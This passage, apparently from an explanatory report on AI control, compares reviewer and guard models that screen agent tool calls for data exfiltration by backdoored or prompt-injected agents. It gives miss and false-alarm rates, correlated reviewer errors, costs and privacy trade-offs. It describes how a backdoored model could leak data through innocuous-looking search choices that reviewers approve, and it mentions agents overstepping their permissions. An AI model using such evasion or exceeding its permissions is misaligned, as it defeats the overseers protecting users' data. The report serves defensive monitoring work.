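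| Judge | WebArena: malicious actions caught | WebArena: harmless cases flagged | τ-Bench: malicious actions caught | τ-Bench: harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89% | 0% | 87.5% | 59% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 29% | 0% | 23% | 34% |

GPT-5 mini made no errors on the web tasks. On the customer service tasks, it missed every attack and flagged most of the harmless cases, which is worse than random guessing. GPT-5 nano caught most attacks in both settings, but a false-positive rate of 59% would mean nearly 1,200 false alarms a day for the research assistant.

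Boisvert and colleagues attribute the difference to context. A judge can recognise a leak only by comparing a call to an outside service with the user's goal and the agent's earlier actions, because such calls aren't malicious in themselves. This is probably harder in customer service, where legitimate work constantly involves names, addresses and payment details.

The judges' instructions may also have mattered. They listed exfiltration among the things to look for on WebArena but not on τ-Bench. The researchers didn't try the fuller instructions on τ-Bench, so the size of any effect is unknown. The difference in instructions can't explain why GPT-5 did worse than its smaller versions on WebArena, where all three had the same instructions. The τ-Bench figures are also imprecise, because that test used only 25 tasks, each run three times.

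Guard models, trained specifically to label content as safe or unsafe, did little to stop the attacks. Two of them, LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian, checked what the agents read and did. The attack success rate stayed at 100% on τ-Bench and fell from 100% to 94% and 95% on WebArena.

Guard models also did badly at screening training data that an attacker had poisoned directly. Granite Guardian flagged 0.1% of the poisoned web samples and Qwen3Guard flagged 1%, and neither flagged any on τ-Bench. AprielGuard flagged 3% on the web data and 4% on τ-Bench. gpt-oss-safeguard flagged the most, at 7% and 8%, but it flagged an even larger share of the harmless samples (9% and 52%). AprielGuard did much better on web traces that contained an openly hostile instruction, but a well-designed trigger doesn't contain one.

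A guard model can also stop attacks by refusing nearly everything. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), a guard model called TS-Guard kept attack rates low on two kinds of prompt injection, but the agent refused 89% and 95% of the time and completed only about 1% of its tasks.

Guard models do better when they can apply the deployer's rules. Jing and colleagues had models review the same operation under different permissions, such as a refund before and after a manager withdrew permission for it. Qwen3Guard, which checks for a fixed list of harmful content, allowed 72 of 80 forbidden requests. The guard gpt-oss-safeguard, which accepts a written policy, made no mistakes on 160 requests, and neither did Qwen3.5-27B, a general model. The research assistant's reviewer should have a written policy on which information may leave and where it may go.

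### Reviewers in current coding agents

Reviewers in commercial coding agents have produced better results, although the tests did not use models with planted backdoors. Anthropic reports that auto mode, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. At that false-positive rate, the research assistant would have eight false alarms a day. The reviewer also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

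*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, which used GPT-5.4 Thinking, caught 99.3% of artificial prompt-injection attacks involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads. The reviewer also caught 90.3% of cases in which an agent went too far without being attacked, and it approved 99.1% of the real requests it reviewed.

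More context also helped a newer version of auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes tests in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding work. The share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information, including whether a code repository was public. The rules also now bar the reviewer from approving exfiltration, even at the user's request.

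In a coding study described in the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused it only about 5% of the time. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, but the decline is a good reason to send people very few calls to review.

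These results don't establish how well a reviewer would catch a leak designed to look like a normal search. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer doesn't protect against a model that strategically hides its intent, because its requests may look harmless. A backdoored model can do the same by signaling through its choice among several reasonable searches, each of which the reviewer may correctly judge to be reasonable.

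### Several chances to catch a leak

A backdoor that leaks repeatedly gives the reviewer more than one chance to catch it. If GPT-5 detects each leaking call at its WebArena rate of 29% and its errors are independent, the chance of catching at least one of five calls is $1 - 0.71^5$, or 82%. If it instead catches either all five or none, the chance stays at 29%. The lower figure is probably closer for a single backdoor. JFrog's model issued the same command in every run, and a reviewer that overlooks a command once is likely to overlook it again.

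Whether the reviewer's errors are independent or repeated, the first call gets through 71% of the time, and that one call is enough to lose the access key. If the company stops the agent at the first detection, an average of about two of the five calls get through with independent errors, and about 3.6 with repeated ones.

A reviewer that missed 5.7% of leaks would stop the first attempt 94% of the time. The company should then take the model out of service. Claude Code and Codex instead explain the refusal to the agent and let it try another approach, stepping in only after repeated refusals, such as three in a row. That suits an honest agent that has made a mistake, but it would give a backdoored agent more chances to leak data.

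A second reviewer helps less than its own detection rate suggests, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this with a formula for the number of independent reviewers that $k$ real ones are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two reviewers' errors. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one statement followed from another. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

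*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier models, even those from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models shared errors even with a different kind of judging model.

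Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of leaks. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same leak 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.39, that would rise to 4.5%, which is still less than half the miss rate of one reviewer. Correlations on tool calls may differ from those on language questions, though.

If either reviewer can block a call, their false alarms also add up. Of 1,215 requests based on formal access rules, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one and correctly approved 757. When Jing and colleagues added gpt-oss-safeguard as a second reviewer, it blocked the one bad request along with 171 permitted ones. A network rule or a canary value may be a better second check, because neither depends on a language model's judgement.

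### Cost, delay and privacy

The cost depends mostly on how much the reviewer reads. At $1 per million tokens, reviewing 2,000 of the research assistant's queries a day would cost $10 if each review took 5,000 tokens. *AgentTrust* (2026) notes that a coding session can exceed 100,000 tokens. Rereading that much for every query would cost $200 a day at the same price, though caching the unchanged part would reduce this.

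Claude Code saves money by reviewing tool calls in two stages. A quick yes-or-no check runs first, and only the calls it flags get a slower review with written reasoning. The first stage alone missed 1.8% of the artificial exfiltration attempts but flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls. The second stage removed most of the false alarms but also cleared some of the exfiltration attempts, so the full system missed 5.7% of them. The research assistant's company could keep the lower miss rate by having a person review every call the first stage flags. That person would see about 170 harmless queries a day, which would take eight and a half hours to review at three minutes each.

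Wu and colleagues measured a median delay of 3.2 seconds per review. An analyst whose question needs four searches in a row would wait about 13 seconds longer, which is tolerable. OpenAI warns that people bypass defences that are slow or raise too many false alarms, so it accepted a slightly lower detection rate in its code reviewer.

Reviewing fewer calls also helps. In an example from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, only 720 of 10,000 actions needed review, because the rest stayed inside the sandbox. The research assistant could search its private documents and a cached index on the company's own servers without review, but every query that leaves the company would still need review.

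A hosted reviewer creates a privacy problem because its provider would receive the analysts' questions and, whenever the agent tried to leak a customer profile, the profile as well. Running the reviewer on the company's own servers avoids this. Qwen3.5-27B's strong results on permission rules suggest that a model small enough to self-host may be adequate. If the reviewer has to be hosted elsewhere, software can replace private values with labels before sending data to it. Caper's report, for example, includes the type of credential that appeared in a command's output but not the credential itself.

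### Could the trusted model do the work itself?

A model that can judge every search might also be able to do the searching itself. If the research assistant's company can run a trusted model on its own servers, it should first test that model on a few weeks of past questions. If the answers are nearly as good as the fine-tune's, the company can use the trusted model directly and no longer needs to run the suspect weights or review their searches.

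Review makes more sense when the fine-tuned model is much better at the subject than the trusted one, or when the trusted model is too expensive to do the whole job. An agent has to find documents, compare them and write an answer, while a reviewer may only need to output one word. Smaller versions of GPT-5 outperformed the full model as judges on WebArena, so a cheap reviewer can sometimes be enough. But Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risks and users' intentions, and using one as the reviewer reduces the saving.

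Privacy can also justify using two models. A company may be willing to send a hosted model its analysts' questions and the agent's proposed searches, but not its customer profiles. The hosted model could serve as the trusted reviewer of those searches, but it couldn't do the research itself because that requires the profiles. The privacy benefit disappears if the reviewer needs the private documents to make good decisions, because it would read nearly everything the agent reads.
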